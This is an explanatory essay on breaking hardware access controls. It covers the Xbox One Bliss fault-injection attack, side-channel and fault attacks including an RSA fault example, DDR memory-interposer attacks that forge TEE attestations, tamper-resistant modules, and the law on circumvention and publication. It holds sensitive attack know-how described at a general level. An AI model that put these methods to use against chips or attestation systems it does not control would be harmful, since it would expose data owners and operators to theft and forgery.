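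The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft couldn't replace. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* gives its size as about 19 kilobytes. The ROM checked two kinds of signature and inserted random delays, so that an attacker trying to disturb a particular step would not know when it would happen. Microsoft also disabled the debugging connections that engineers normally use to watch a chip run.

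Chen claimed in 2019 that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both lasted almost six years without a hack that allowed piracy. This overstated the PlayStation 4's record, because hackers had been running copied games on consoles with old firmware since 2018. The Xbox claim has held up better, although 3mdeb reports that Chen also described a group that stripped Xbox chips layer by layer and defeated some of their protections. If so, the first break came before 2019 but didn't lead to piracy, and either the group kept its method private or Microsoft had commissioned the work.

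### How much was the design, and how much the incentives?

Microsoft also gave people less reason to attack the Xbox One. Anybody could switch a shop-bought console into a developer mode and run their own programs, though not other companies' games. fail0verflow thought hackers had attacked the PS3 because Sony withdrew Linux from it, and the developer mode removed much of that motive. Microsoft had heard similar advice as early as 2007. In *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, bunnie (Andrew Huang, who broke the security of the original Xbox) described a long talk with the company's security architects about letting hobbyists' software run without enabling piracy. Many Xbox One games also came out on the PC, where pirates could copy them more easily.

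A software attack in 2024 illustrates both effects. Two researchers released Collateral Damage, which gave owners control of the part of the system that runs apps. But De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reported that developer mode already offered the same access and that the attack did not allow piracy. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the next software version and withdrew the app that the attack used, according to Xbox One Research (2024), a hobbyists' site. Owners who wanted to keep the flaw had to stop updating.

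It isn't possible to say how much of the Xbox One's long resistance to hacking was due to its engineering and how much to a shortage of motivated attackers. The engineering probably mattered a good deal, since the console that was finally hacked took an expert a great deal of work.

### The 2026 break

That expert was Markus Gaasedelen, who presented an attack called Bliss in March 2026. He interrupted the processor's power twice during start-up, each time for a tiny fraction of a second. The first interruption made the boot ROM skip the code that sets up memory protection, and the other made it jump to data he had supplied. Gaasedelen had to build new tools because he couldn't see what the chip was doing (Schneier, 2026, *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*).

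Finding the right timing took between about 100,000 and several million restarts. Even with the right timing, each of the two interruptions worked only about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so both worked together in about one attempt in 10,000. Some outlets reported a success rate of one in a million. At one attempt a second, 10,000 attempts would take almost three hours and a million more than 11 days, so the difference matters a lot to anyone hoping to sell the attack.

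Bliss gives the attacker control before the boot ROM checks any signatures or derives any keys, so he can decrypt and change all the software that runs afterwards. Microsoft can't prevent this with an update. But the attack works only on the original 2013 model (TweakTown, *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*; Pure Xbox, *The day has finally arrived*, 2026). The One S of 2016 and the One X of 2017 have revised chips, and nobody seems to have announced a version of the attack for either by October 2026.

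TechSpot reported speculation that somebody would build the timing into a modchip, which might bring the cost per console below Microsoft's $600 target. A modchip is unlikely to do Microsoft much harm, because the company replaced the Xbox One with the Series X and S in November 2020. The technology stayed on the market longer in other products. AMD, which made the chip, later developed its console security into memory encryption for servers, according to CRN's *AMD's Xbox, PlayStation Work Led To A Big Security Feature In EPYC*.

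### Time to first break and useful life

The 12 years that the Xbox One lasted mean more when set against the seven years before Microsoft replaced it. For the Switch and the iPhone X, attackers were much earlier:

| Device | On sale | Public boot ROM break | Time to break | Main period of use | Share of that period before the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nintendo Switch, early units | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | just over 8 years | 13% |
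| iPhone X | November 2017 | September 2019 | just under 2 years | just under 6 years | about a third |
| Xbox One, original model | November 2013 | March 2026 | over 12 years | 7 years | all of it |

The period of use ends when a console's successor goes on sale, or when Apple stops giving the phone major new versions of iOS. This is a rough estimate of how long the control was valuable to its maker, because people keep using old devices and a protected secret might stay valuable long after the hardware is obsolete.

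The time also depends on which product's release it is counted from. The checkm8 exploit came out almost eight years after the iPhone 4S but two years after the iPhone X, though both had the same boot ROM mistake. Reusing an old design in a new product doesn't restart the period of safety, since attackers may already have made much progress toward breaking it.

A security chip's long life may mean little if attackers had an easier route. Leong (2026), in *Modder Finally Defeats Sony's Legendary 26-Year-Old PS2 Security Chip*, reports that somebody broke the PlayStation 2's security chip in September 2026, after four years of work, when the console was 26 years old. But pirates had been using modchips to play copied discs on it since its early years, so the chip outlasted the control it was part of by more than two decades.

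For a control that the maker can repair, the time to first break matters less than how often attackers succeed and how quickly the maker responds. If each repair lasts 12 months and the maker then takes a month to produce the next one, the control works for 12 months out of every 13, or 92% of the time. If an unrepairable control lasts three years on a device people use for six, it works for 50% of that time. The repairable control is therefore better for a television service, provided the repairs also reach the pirates' devices. It is not better for protecting a secret that an attacker could copy in the month before the next repair.

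These lifetimes come from a period when people did nearly all the searching for flaws themselves. *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, October 2026) describes a reported break of the Switch 2, about 16 months after the console's release, with help from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The break has limitations, and it isn't clear how much of the work Codex did. If such tools cut the labour needed for a first break, a chip designed today may not last as long as the Xbox One did, even if it is equally well engineered.

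## Attackers who own the chip

Microsoft designed the Xbox One's security to withstand attacks by the console's owner, and most access controls need to do the same. An outsider who attacks a computer over the internet has only the access its software allows, and each attempt could alert someone. An owner can work on a chip in private for years and ruin a few dozen chips in the process. He also controls the chip's power supply, its temperature, the software around it and every wire that leaves the package. Finding the right timing for the attack on the Xbox One took at least 100,000 restarts, which is tedious but possible for an owner and impossible for an intruder in someone else's data centre.

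IBM once sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations with teams of specialists. In *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson calls this classification a bit dated, because clever outsiders now rent equipment that only the funded organisations used to have.

### Four kinds of physical attack

The wires between chips are often the easiest target because attackers can reach them without opening a chip's package. One generation of pay-TV cards had a separate cryptographic chip that computed the key for the current programme whether or not the viewer had paid, then passed it to the main chip, which checked for payment. Pirates tapped the wire between the two. On a server, the attacker needs an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket, and a logic analyser, an instrument that records fast digital signals. Both can be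 cheap. Interpreting the recording takes most of the skill. Other people can reuse the board design and software, but they need physical access to each machine they attack.

Attackers can also measure a chip's power consumption or radio emissions, which vary with the instructions it runs and the data it handles. Smartcard makers had known since the 1980s that these measurements might reveal keys, and had patented some crude countermeasures, but in 1998 the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed how to extract keys this way efficiently. The attack relies more on signal processing than on expensive equipment, and it doesn't destroy the chip. It has to be repeated for every key, so it scales badly when each chip has its own, but a secret shared by many chips, such as KeeLoq's manufacturer key, only has to be extracted once.

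A third approach is to induce a fault, with a laser or a brief drop in voltage, so that the chip skips a step or miscalculates. The equipment ranges from homemade circuits to laboratory lasers, and finding the right moment to induce the fault can take months. But a manufacturer may then be able to build that timing into a modchip, so this approach can scale better than the others.

A single faulty signature can sometimes reveal a chip's secret key. In RSA, a common signature method, the public key includes the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can forge signatures. Many chips save time by computing a signature in two halves, one for each prime. In a toy example, the primes are 5 and 11, and their product is 55. To check a signature on the message 2, the recipient cubes the signature, subtracts 2 and sees whether the result is a multiple of 55. The correct signature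 is 18, since 18³ − 2 = 5,830 = 106 × 55. If a fault spoils only the half that belongs to 11, the chip might output 8 instead. Then 8³ − 2 = 510, which is a multiple of 5 but not of 11, so the largest common factor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes. Computers can find common factors quickly even when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

Careful programmers make the chip check its own signature before releasing it, because a faulty signature can reveal the key. Attackers can sometimes induce the fault with software instead of a laser. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD servers that can recover a full-size RSA key from a single faulty signature.

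The most laborious method is to open the package and probe or edit the circuit. Probing stations, which are microscopes with very fine needles, are available second-hand. A focused ion beam, which can cut microscopic wires and lay down new ones, rents for about $100 an hour according to Anderson, who thinks skilled reverse engineers are now scarcer than the machines. From 1995, card makers covered their chips with a sensor wire, and a chip would erase its keys if it detected that the wire was cut or shorted. But a smartcard has no power of its own, so it can't react until somebody plugs it in, and an attacker with an ion beam can get through an unpowered shield fairly easily. This method scales worst because each chip needs hours of expert work and may not survive.

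### What encrypted memory gives away

A server's TEE is exposed to the cheapest of these methods because most of its data sits in memory modules outside the processor. The processor encrypts the data before sending it out, but on current servers the encryption is deterministic. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*).

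Suppose a program stores a medical test result, positive or negative, at a fixed address. An attacker watching the memory can't decrypt anything, but he sees only two different ciphertexts, one for each result. If he learns one patient's result in some other way, he can work out everyone else's.

Intel's earlier version of SGX, for PCs, didn't have this weakness, because the encryption changed with every write. It also checked that nobody had altered the data or put back an old copy. But it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel wanted to protect a terabyte on servers, so the company gave up those features.

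Since September 2025 researchers have published four attacks that exploit the resulting weaknesses:

| Attack | Made public | Type of memory | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | under €50 |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | under $1,000 |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | under $200 |

In the WireTap attack, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University intercepted data without altering it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the team extracted an SGX signing key in under 45 minutes. They used it to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, and received the secret that the network's encryption depended on.

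For Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham placed an interposer between the processor and memory. It made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, and the researchers used the overlap to extract protected data from Intel and AMD servers.

### TEE.fail

Both of those attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier research had estimated that the equipment for this sort of attack cost about $170,000, and some companies had reassured their users that it required a specialised laboratory. The TEE.fail team spent less than $1,000 by buying supplies second-hand and using tweezers, simple soldering irons and an outdated logic analyser.

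Their equipment could monitor only one of the server's 16 or more memory channels, so they also had to control the operating system to steer the data they wanted onto that channel. This would be a serious obstacle for a visitor with physical access to the server, but not for the owner, who already controls the operating system. Estimates of how long the attack takes differ. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report of three minutes, while the Ritual engineer's review gives about 15 minutes.

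On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server, the team extracted the key that underlies attestation for both of Intel's TEEs, SGX (which protects part of a program) and TDX (which protects a whole virtual machine). They needed to record only one signing operation. The server had every available security update, and Intel's attestation system rated it "UpToDate", the highest level of trust. With the key, the researchers could sign attestations for software running with no protection. One forged TDX attestation passed verification even though its description of the software was nonsense. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

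The result for AMD was narrower. The team attacked Zen 5 server processors, whose newest protection, Ciphertext Hiding, stops a malicious host's software from viewing encrypted memory but doesn't stop anyone from observing the wires that carry the data. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. They didn't report extracting AMD's attestation keys. Sakurai attributes the difference to Intel keeping its attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them.

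Reports that TEE.fail "broke" Nvidia's confidential computing need similar care. When a customer uses a protected Nvidia processor, the processor attests to itself and the server's CPU attests to the virtual machine that controls the processor. The team forged the CPU's attestation and combined it with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, which the verifier accepted as if it had come from the team's own. They could then run an AI chatbot's interface and a programming tool without any TEE protection while still passing Nvidia's checks. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip, and better tamper resistance in the chip wouldn't have prevented the attack, because nothing tied the chip to the machine that presented its attestation.

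The team also returned to Secret Network, which depended on a single master key shared by all its validators (the computers that run the network). The researchers read one validator's private key from memory and used it to obtain the master key, without needing Intel's attestation key. The network's currency was worth about $57 million at the time. Giving every processor its own attestation key had not helped the network's users, because its designers still had all the validators share one master key.

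The Hacker News found no evidence in October 2025 that criminals had used the attack. That is only mildly reassuring, since an owner who reads his own server's memory has no reason to tell anyone.

### "Out of scope"

Neither Intel nor AMD disputed the findings. Intel said physical attacks of this type were outside the scope of its protections and that TEE.fail didn't change this. AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to Wombatech's *new physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

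The companies have a point. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that the threat models for these products, which define the attacks they are meant to withstand, had always excluded physical ones. Many of the systems that TEE.fail broke let anyone join with a server at home if it produced a valid attestation. Their designers were relying on physical protection that the chipmakers had explicitly declined to offer.

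The industry also sells TEEs as a way to protect data from the cloud provider itself, which can open its own servers. Customers who take this claim literally might reasonably expect protection from the provider's technicians as well as its software, but TEEs protect them only from attacks through software. That protection is still useful, because software attacks are easier to hide than physical ones and easier to repeat across thousands of machines, but it is probably less than many buyers thought they had.

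Intel could at least revoke a stolen key. The TEE.fail team set up a bot that produced fake attestations on request, all signed with one genuine key. Within two weeks of the announcement, Intel had updated its revocation list so that verifiers would reject them. A verifier with an old copy of the list would still accept the forgeries, as did the sample program supplied with the bot. As with Blu-ray, revocation also does little against a thief who keeps the theft secret.

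### Repairs and new attacks in 2026

A real repair would require different memory encryption circuits, and Intel told the researchers that it could not change those with an update. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic. Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Security isn't the stated reason, though, and TEE.fail also worked on the replacement, TDX. Intel's planned improvements to TDX include better attestation and protected connections to other devices, which would be useful but wouldn't stop anyone from watching the memory.

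The attacks have become cheaper. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes an interposer that silently discards data on its way to memory. The processor later reads back the old value, which decrypts correctly because it was once genuine. A counter would normally prevent this kind of replay attack, as on Nvidia's encrypted link, but server processors don't keep counters for their memory. The researchers took full control of protected virtual machines on Intel TDX and forged attestations. The effect on AMD was more limited. Both companies again said the attack was outside their threat models.

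They respond differently to attacks that need only software. AMD released updates for StackWarp. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reported that AMD also released updates for Fabricked, which let a dishonest cloud provider read protected memory and forge attestations without touching the machine. But updates may not undo all the damage. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's Milan processors that extracted the secret seed behind a chip's attestation keys. An update can block that attack, but the seed is part of the chip, and an attacker who has already copied it still has it.

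AMD does offer resistance to physical attack in other products. Most fast chips sit face down in their packages, and silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker who thins the exposed back can watch the transistors switch without disturbing any shield on the front. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that a new family, Versal TR, has a second piece of silicon bonded over the back, with sensors that stop the chip from starting if someone tampers with it or removes it. AMD cautions that this doesn't make the chips tamper-proof. They are specialised parts for customers such as defence contractors, and samples aren't due until the second half of 2027.

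### Checking who has the machine

Since the chipmakers wouldn't fix the hardware, users started asking where it was. Ordinary attestation doesn't tell them, because it identifies only the chip and its software. A server in an attacker's garage can produce the same statement as one in Google's data centre. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a related problem: an attacker can silently redirect a customer's connection from the intended server to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

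The usual remedy is a list of approved machines. Every server processor has a unique identifier, which appears in its attestation or in the accompanying certificates. The organisation that runs the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the customer checks that it matches the one the processor presents. A key stolen from a different machine is then useless, because the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. In Sakurai's prototype, the check added about five milliseconds.

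Several versions of this exist. AMD offers one, mainly to cloud companies. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is open to any owner but covers only Intel's TEEs. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of machines and their locations. So far, people have to inspect each machine in person, which the Ritual engineer thinks won't scale.

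That review also looked at how blockchain networks responded to WireTap and TEE.fail. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a server or began to do so, and none said that a valid attestation alone would be enough. Secret Network, for example, now admits machines in Microsoft's cloud automatically but requires approval for others.

These lists replace trust in the chip with trust in whoever guards it. That may be a good exchange for a large cloud provider. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security, and an attacker would have to get an interposer past all of them, install it in a running server and remove it. Guards help less against a dishonest employee or a government that orders the company to cooperate. The lists do nothing when the control is meant to restrain the chip's owner, as it often would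 be with exported AI chips.

### The IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 shows what is needed to protect a computer from people who physically possess it. IBM designed it to withstand funded organisations, and it passed the US government's highest level of physical tests. Its layers of defence developed in response to a long series of attacks on simpler modules.

Early bank modules had switches that disconnected the power to the key memory when somebody opened the lid, so attackers cut through the casing. Makers then set the electronics in hard epoxy, which a patient attacker could scrape away with a knife. IBM wound fine wire through the epoxy so that breaking the wire would erase the keys. But slow sandblasting could expose the wire without breaking it, and the attacker could then connect a bypass.

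The 4758 instead had a flexible sensor sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors running through it. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker would have trouble even finding the conductors. A solid aluminium shield blocked radio emissions, and IBM put it inside the sheet so that nobody could cut a slot in it to serve as an antenna. A filter on the power supply kept attackers from using it to learn what the processor was doing. Unlike a smartcard, a module of this kind has a battery, so its sensors work even when it is unplugged.

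An attacker can also recover keys from a module's memory after it loses power. One module had held the same master keys for so many years that about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values at power-up, which was enough to recover the keys. Very cold memory keeps its contents for minutes after losing power, so an attacker could freeze a module before cutting it open. The better modules therefore have temperature alarms.

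Anderson's team tried for much of 2000 to 2005 to get through the hardware and failed. One university group's failure is decent evidence, though not proof, that good physical protection can survive disclosure. IBM put the processor, the memory and the wires between them inside one sensor sheet, whereas a server sends its data across an open circuit board to memory modules that anybody can unplug. IBM could do this because a device for checking PINs is small and nobody needs to upgrade its memory. A server that needs a terabyte of memory would be much harder to enclose.

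The leaks of PINs and keys that Anderson and Mike Bond found in the banking software came largely from commands that IBM had kept for compatibility with older equipment. They were hard to fix permanently because Visa sometimes required new operations for its payment network, which could introduce new flaws in every bank's modules at once. Most competing products were worse. According to Anderson, many banks now buy expensive modules mainly to satisfy auditors and rely on other controls to keep attackers away from the modules.

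The government's standard covered little about command interfaces, and its physical tests also left a large gap between levels 3 and 4. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels of protection, but the government adopted only the lowest three and the highest, which it called level 4. Experts often found level 3 devices easy to break.

### Resisting tampering and revealing it

A tamper-resistant device has to work unsupervised. It must withstand every method available to its owner throughout its service life, including methods invented after it leaves the factory. It needs power for its sensors, and it has to distinguish attacks from accidents. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, so a module that erases itself when frozen may do so in transit. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that were dead when they arrived. A bank can reload its keys from a backup, but if a device erased the only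 copy of a key, a false alarm would make it permanently unusable.

A tamper-evident device can be much simpler, because it only has to show that somebody interfered. Military couriers used to carry paper keys in containers that showed whether anyone had opened them. If someone had, the recipient could discard the keys before anybody encrypted anything with them, so a thief gained nothing. A seal on a working server doesn't offer this advantage, because whatever the attacker copied was already in use.

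Inspection is the difficult part, because inspectors need access to the site, a reliable record of what the untouched device looked like and enough expertise to recognise a change. Somebody must also be willing to act on what they find. Banks used to send a guard with the engineer who serviced their security modules, in theory to make sure he didn't drill into one. Anderson thought it unreasonable to expect a minimum-wage guard to know which of the engineer's tools were legitimate. Memory interposers pose a similar problem, because technicians often replace memory modules. An attacker could presumably swap the interposer for an ordinary module before the next inspection, unless a seal covered the sockets.

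Inspectors can save money by checking a sample. Suppose an owner has 1,000 sealed devices and has tampered with 10 of them, and inspectors open 100 at random. Each altered device has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Detection is almost certain if the owner has altered 100 devices, but the chance falls to 10% if he has altered only one. Sampling is therefore a good defence when an attacker has to modify many chips to gain much, but a poor one when a single chip contains a key that works everywhere.

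## Law after disclosure

A maker that can't repair its chip can still go to court. Makers have used the law to try to stop people from taking chips apart, breaking their access controls, selling tools for doing so, and publishing what they found. These efforts have relied on different laws and had very different results.

### Taking a chip apart

Reverse engineering a chip is mostly legal in the United States. The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 lets the owners of mask works, the patterns of a chip's layers, stop other people from copying them. But the text of the act, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, allows anyone to reproduce a pattern solely to teach, analyse or evaluate the techniques and circuits in it, and to use the results in an original chip. The act doesn't protect ideas or methods of operation, so it doesn't cover a cipher.

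Legal protection for a chip's layout lasts only ten years. If Philips's original MIFARE Classic layout qualified in 1994, its protection ended by the end of 2004, three years before researchers announced that they had photographed the circuits. Later versions of the chip might have had their own terms of protection.

Trade secret law generally doesn't prohibit reverse engineering. The U.S. Code (2021) excludes it from the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, and ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017) notes that every state's law also permits it. The EU Trade Secrets Directive, in the chapter *Acquisition, use and disclosure of trade secrets*, lets people study, disassemble and test any publicly available product. They may also do this with other products they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. A maker that lends chips to a few customers under contract is therefore in a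 stronger legal position than one that sells them in shops.

The law is much stricter about theft. The directive prohibits copying a company's files without authorisation. It also prohibits using information if the user knew, or should have known, that it came from somebody who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. An engineer who built a product from Nvidia's stolen source code would have trouble claiming he had worked it out himself.

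US prosecutors charged Igor Serebryany under the Economic Espionage Act, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime, for sending DirecTV's card documents to pirate websites. He pleaded guilty in 2003 and received five years' probation. The prosecution may have discouraged other employees of document-copying firms, but it couldn't take the documents back from the pirates. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*, the act applies abroad only if the offender is a US national or someone in the US does something to further the crime.

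### Breaking controls and supplying tools

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, is the main American law against breaking access controls. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* gives the basic rule: "No person shall circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" protected by copyright. The section also prohibits supplying tools for circumvention. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act or device, and a first offence committed wilfully and for profit can bring five years in prison.

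Congress included permanent exceptions in section 1201 for some kinds of reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* cautions that each applies only in the circumstances the statute defines. The reverse engineering exception, for example, is for making programs work together. Digital Law Online records that a congressional committee thought section 1201 didn't cover testing an encryption algorithm, because copyright doesn't protect mathematical formulas. On this view, a researcher needs no exception to analyse a cipher on paper, but may need one to get past the protection on a chip's firmware.

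Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions to the ban on circumvention. The one most relevant to chips covers good-faith security research. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, researchers must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator. They must also work in a setting designed to avoid harm and use the results primarily to improve security.

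This exemption used to be narrower. In the 2018 rulemaking, the computer scientists Felten and Halderman objected that it covered only certain categories of device, that it required a "controlled" environment, and that researchers could lose it by breaking some other law. The current version drops the list of devices and the word "controlled". It still includes a warning that other laws apply, but researchers no longer have to comply with them to qualify for the exemption.

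The exemptions for ordinary owners name particular products. Owners may unlock phones, smart televisions and routers to run other software, and may bypass controls to repair consumer devices and restaurant equipment. The repair exemption for games consoles covers only the optical drive, and the owner must restore the protection afterwards. None of these exemptions mentions data-centre processors. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused a broader repair exemption for commercial and industrial equipment because it found too little evidence of need, according to the Federal Register (2024). A data-centre operator could therefore invoke the research exemption to test a control for flaws, but probably not to remove it and keep using the chip.

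The Copyright Office also refused an exemption for research on harmful outputs from generative AI. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported this as the refusal of an exemption for AI security research, but the existing security research exemption remained in force. The Office said the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own online platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

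The current exemptions run until October 2027. The Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) describes a notice of 28 October 2026 proposing to renew all but one of them. The exception is medical device repair, which the Office will consider again because opponents raised meaningful objections. A federal appeals court had rejected an industry challenge to that exemption in September (Weld, *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*, 2026).

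A temporary exemption doesn't allow anyone to supply tools for breaking access controls. According to an overview by the U.S. Copyright Office, the rulemaking that grants these exemptions can't lift the ban on supplying them, although a few of the permanent exceptions allow some sharing. A researcher may therefore be free to break the control on his own device but not to publish a program that does it for other people.

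Copyright owners and makers regularly use this rule to have software removed from the internet. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reports that GitHub, the code-sharing site, received more circumvention claims in 2025 than in any earlier year it had reported on. GitHub attributed the record partly to a few very large takedowns. The number of claims doesn't measure how many copies remained elsewhere.

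### Does section 1201 protect computing power?

Section 1201 protects controls on access to copyrighted works, but an off-switch on an AI chip controls access to computing power. Two cases from 2004 suggest that this difference matters.

Chamberlain made garage-door openers designed to accept only a changing code from the remote. Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them without using that system. Chamberlain argued that its code controlled access to the copyrighted software inside the opener, and that Skylink was supplying a tool to circumvent it. The Federal Circuit appeals court ruled for Skylink. Pinsent Masons' *Garage door copyright ruling upheld on appeal* quotes the lower court judge's view that homeowners can expect to get into their garages even if they lose the original remote.

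The appeals court held that the DMCA had created a new kind of liability but no new property right. Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004) explains that a copyright owner must therefore show that the circumvention is reasonably related to a right that copyright law protects. Homeowners had bought the software along with the opener, so they were free to run it. The court worried that otherwise any company could add software and a simple lock to its product and use the DMCA to exclude competing accessories.

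Lexmark, a printer maker, sold discounted toner cartridges to customers who agreed to return the empties. A chip on each cartridge identified it to the printer, which wouldn't work without the correct response. Static Control made a chip that imitated Lexmark's so other companies could sell refilled cartridges. Lexmark won an injunction in the trial court, but the Sixth Circuit overturned it.

The Sixth Circuit's reasoning was narrower than the Federal Circuit's. Anyone who bought a Lexmark printer could read its control program from the memory, because Lexmark hadn't encrypted it. The cartridge check stopped people from using the printer, but it didn't control access to the program. The judges compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door is open.

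Suppose a manufacturer sells a chip that stops calculating when its licence expires, and the owner disables the licence check to run his own programs or ones he has permission to use. If he could already read the chip's firmware, *Lexmark* suggests that disabling the check didn't give him access to anything copyrighted. The manufacturer would have a better case if he had to decrypt the firmware. But under *Chamberlain*, it would still have to connect the decryption to a right under copyright law, and an owner who only wants to use a chip he has paid for might not be infringing one.

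American courts disagree about that last requirement. In 2010, in *MDY v. Blizzard*, a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that section 1201 can apply without any connection to infringement. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Nvidia and many of its competitors are based, so a company might win there with a claim that would fail under *Chamberlain*. Even in California, the control has to protect a copyrighted work, and it is doubtful that a licence check protecting only the chip's arithmetic would meet that requirement.

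Congress could prohibit tampering with chip controls directly, so that nobody would have to prove that an off-switch protects a copyright. It did something similar for satellite television by prohibiting devices meant mainly for decrypting broadcasts without authorisation. A bill on AI chips, such as the proposed Chip Security Act, could include such a rule.

### Publishing code and keys

DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs, led to two American lawsuits with opposite outcomes. Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, posted the program on his website in November 1999. Eight film studios sued him under section 1201. He lost at trial in 2000, and the Second Circuit upheld the decision in 2001 in *Universal v. Corley*.

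The Second Circuit accepted that computer code is speech, but said that DeCSS also had a function, since a user could decrypt a film with it without reading any of the code. The government needs less justification to regulate a program's function than to suppress an opinion. The court therefore upheld an injunction barring Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it.

The trial judge knew that copies of the program were already all over the internet. He issued the injunction anyway, partly because refusing would have rewarded people for spreading a program as fast as possible. That is a reasonable concern for future cases, but the injunction did not make DVDs secure again.

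In *DVD CCA v. Bunner*, the DVD industry relied on trade secret law. Andrew Bunner had found DeCSS online and reposted it. The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that free speech didn't prevent an injunction if the industry could prove its trade secret claim. In 2004 a lower appeals court found that the industry hadn't proved it, because there was no evidence that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program.

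The industry won one case and lost the other because section 1201 prohibits a circumvention tool even if it has already been published, while a trade secret claim requires the information to still be secret. A company that relies on trade secret law therefore has to act before the information spreads, which may take only a few hours.

Norway also prosecuted Jon Lech Johansen, who had helped to write DeCSS. Two courts acquitted him in 2003, largely because he was entitled to watch films he had bought. The acquittals left Johansen free to write more programs, even though the studios could stop an American magazine from publishing DeCSS.

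Trying to suppress a short leaked key can make it spread faster. In 2007 lawyers for AACS LA, which ran the encryption system for Blu-ray, demanded that websites remove a leaked processing key. When the news site Digg complied on 1 May, its users reposted the key so many times that the site gave up deleting it. Hundreds of thousands of web pages soon contained it. Revoking the key, which AACS LA had already planned to do, was a better response, at least for future discs.

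After fail0verflow recovered the PlayStation 3's private signing key, George Hotz, a hacker in New Jersey, published another important PS3 key in January 2011. Sony sued Hotz and members of fail0verflow in California, accusing them of violating section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law.

A judge temporarily ordered Hotz to take down the material and hand over his equipment, but the case settled before any court decided whether he had broken the law. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to a permanent ban on similar work on Sony's products. He kept to the settlement, but the key stayed online. One of Sony's marketing accounts had reposted it on Twitter by mistake.

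### The MIFARE and Megamos papers

Whether to block publication is a harder question for research papers than for programs and keys, because papers explain why a control failed and help customers decide whether to replace it. Two European courts considered requests to block such papers, and Flavio Garcia worked on both papers.

Garcia and his colleagues at Radboud University told NXP and the Dutch government in March 2008 that they had broken the MIFARE Classic. They planned to publish in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them, partly to give its customers more time to improve their systems.

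In July the court refused to block publication, and the paper appeared as planned. The court gave considerable weight to freedom of expression and to the public interest in learning about serious faults in a widely used chip. It also held that any damage to NXP would come from making and selling a defective chip, not from publishing the paper.

Boston's transit authority tried something similar in August and won a temporary order that stopped three MIT students from giving a conference talk about weaknesses in the city's fare cards. Ten days later another judge declined to extend the order because he thought the CFAA covered sending harmful code to a computer and didn't cover giving a talk. By then the students had missed the conference, but its organisers had already handed out the students' slides. The transit authority had also attached the students' confidential report to its public court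 papers.

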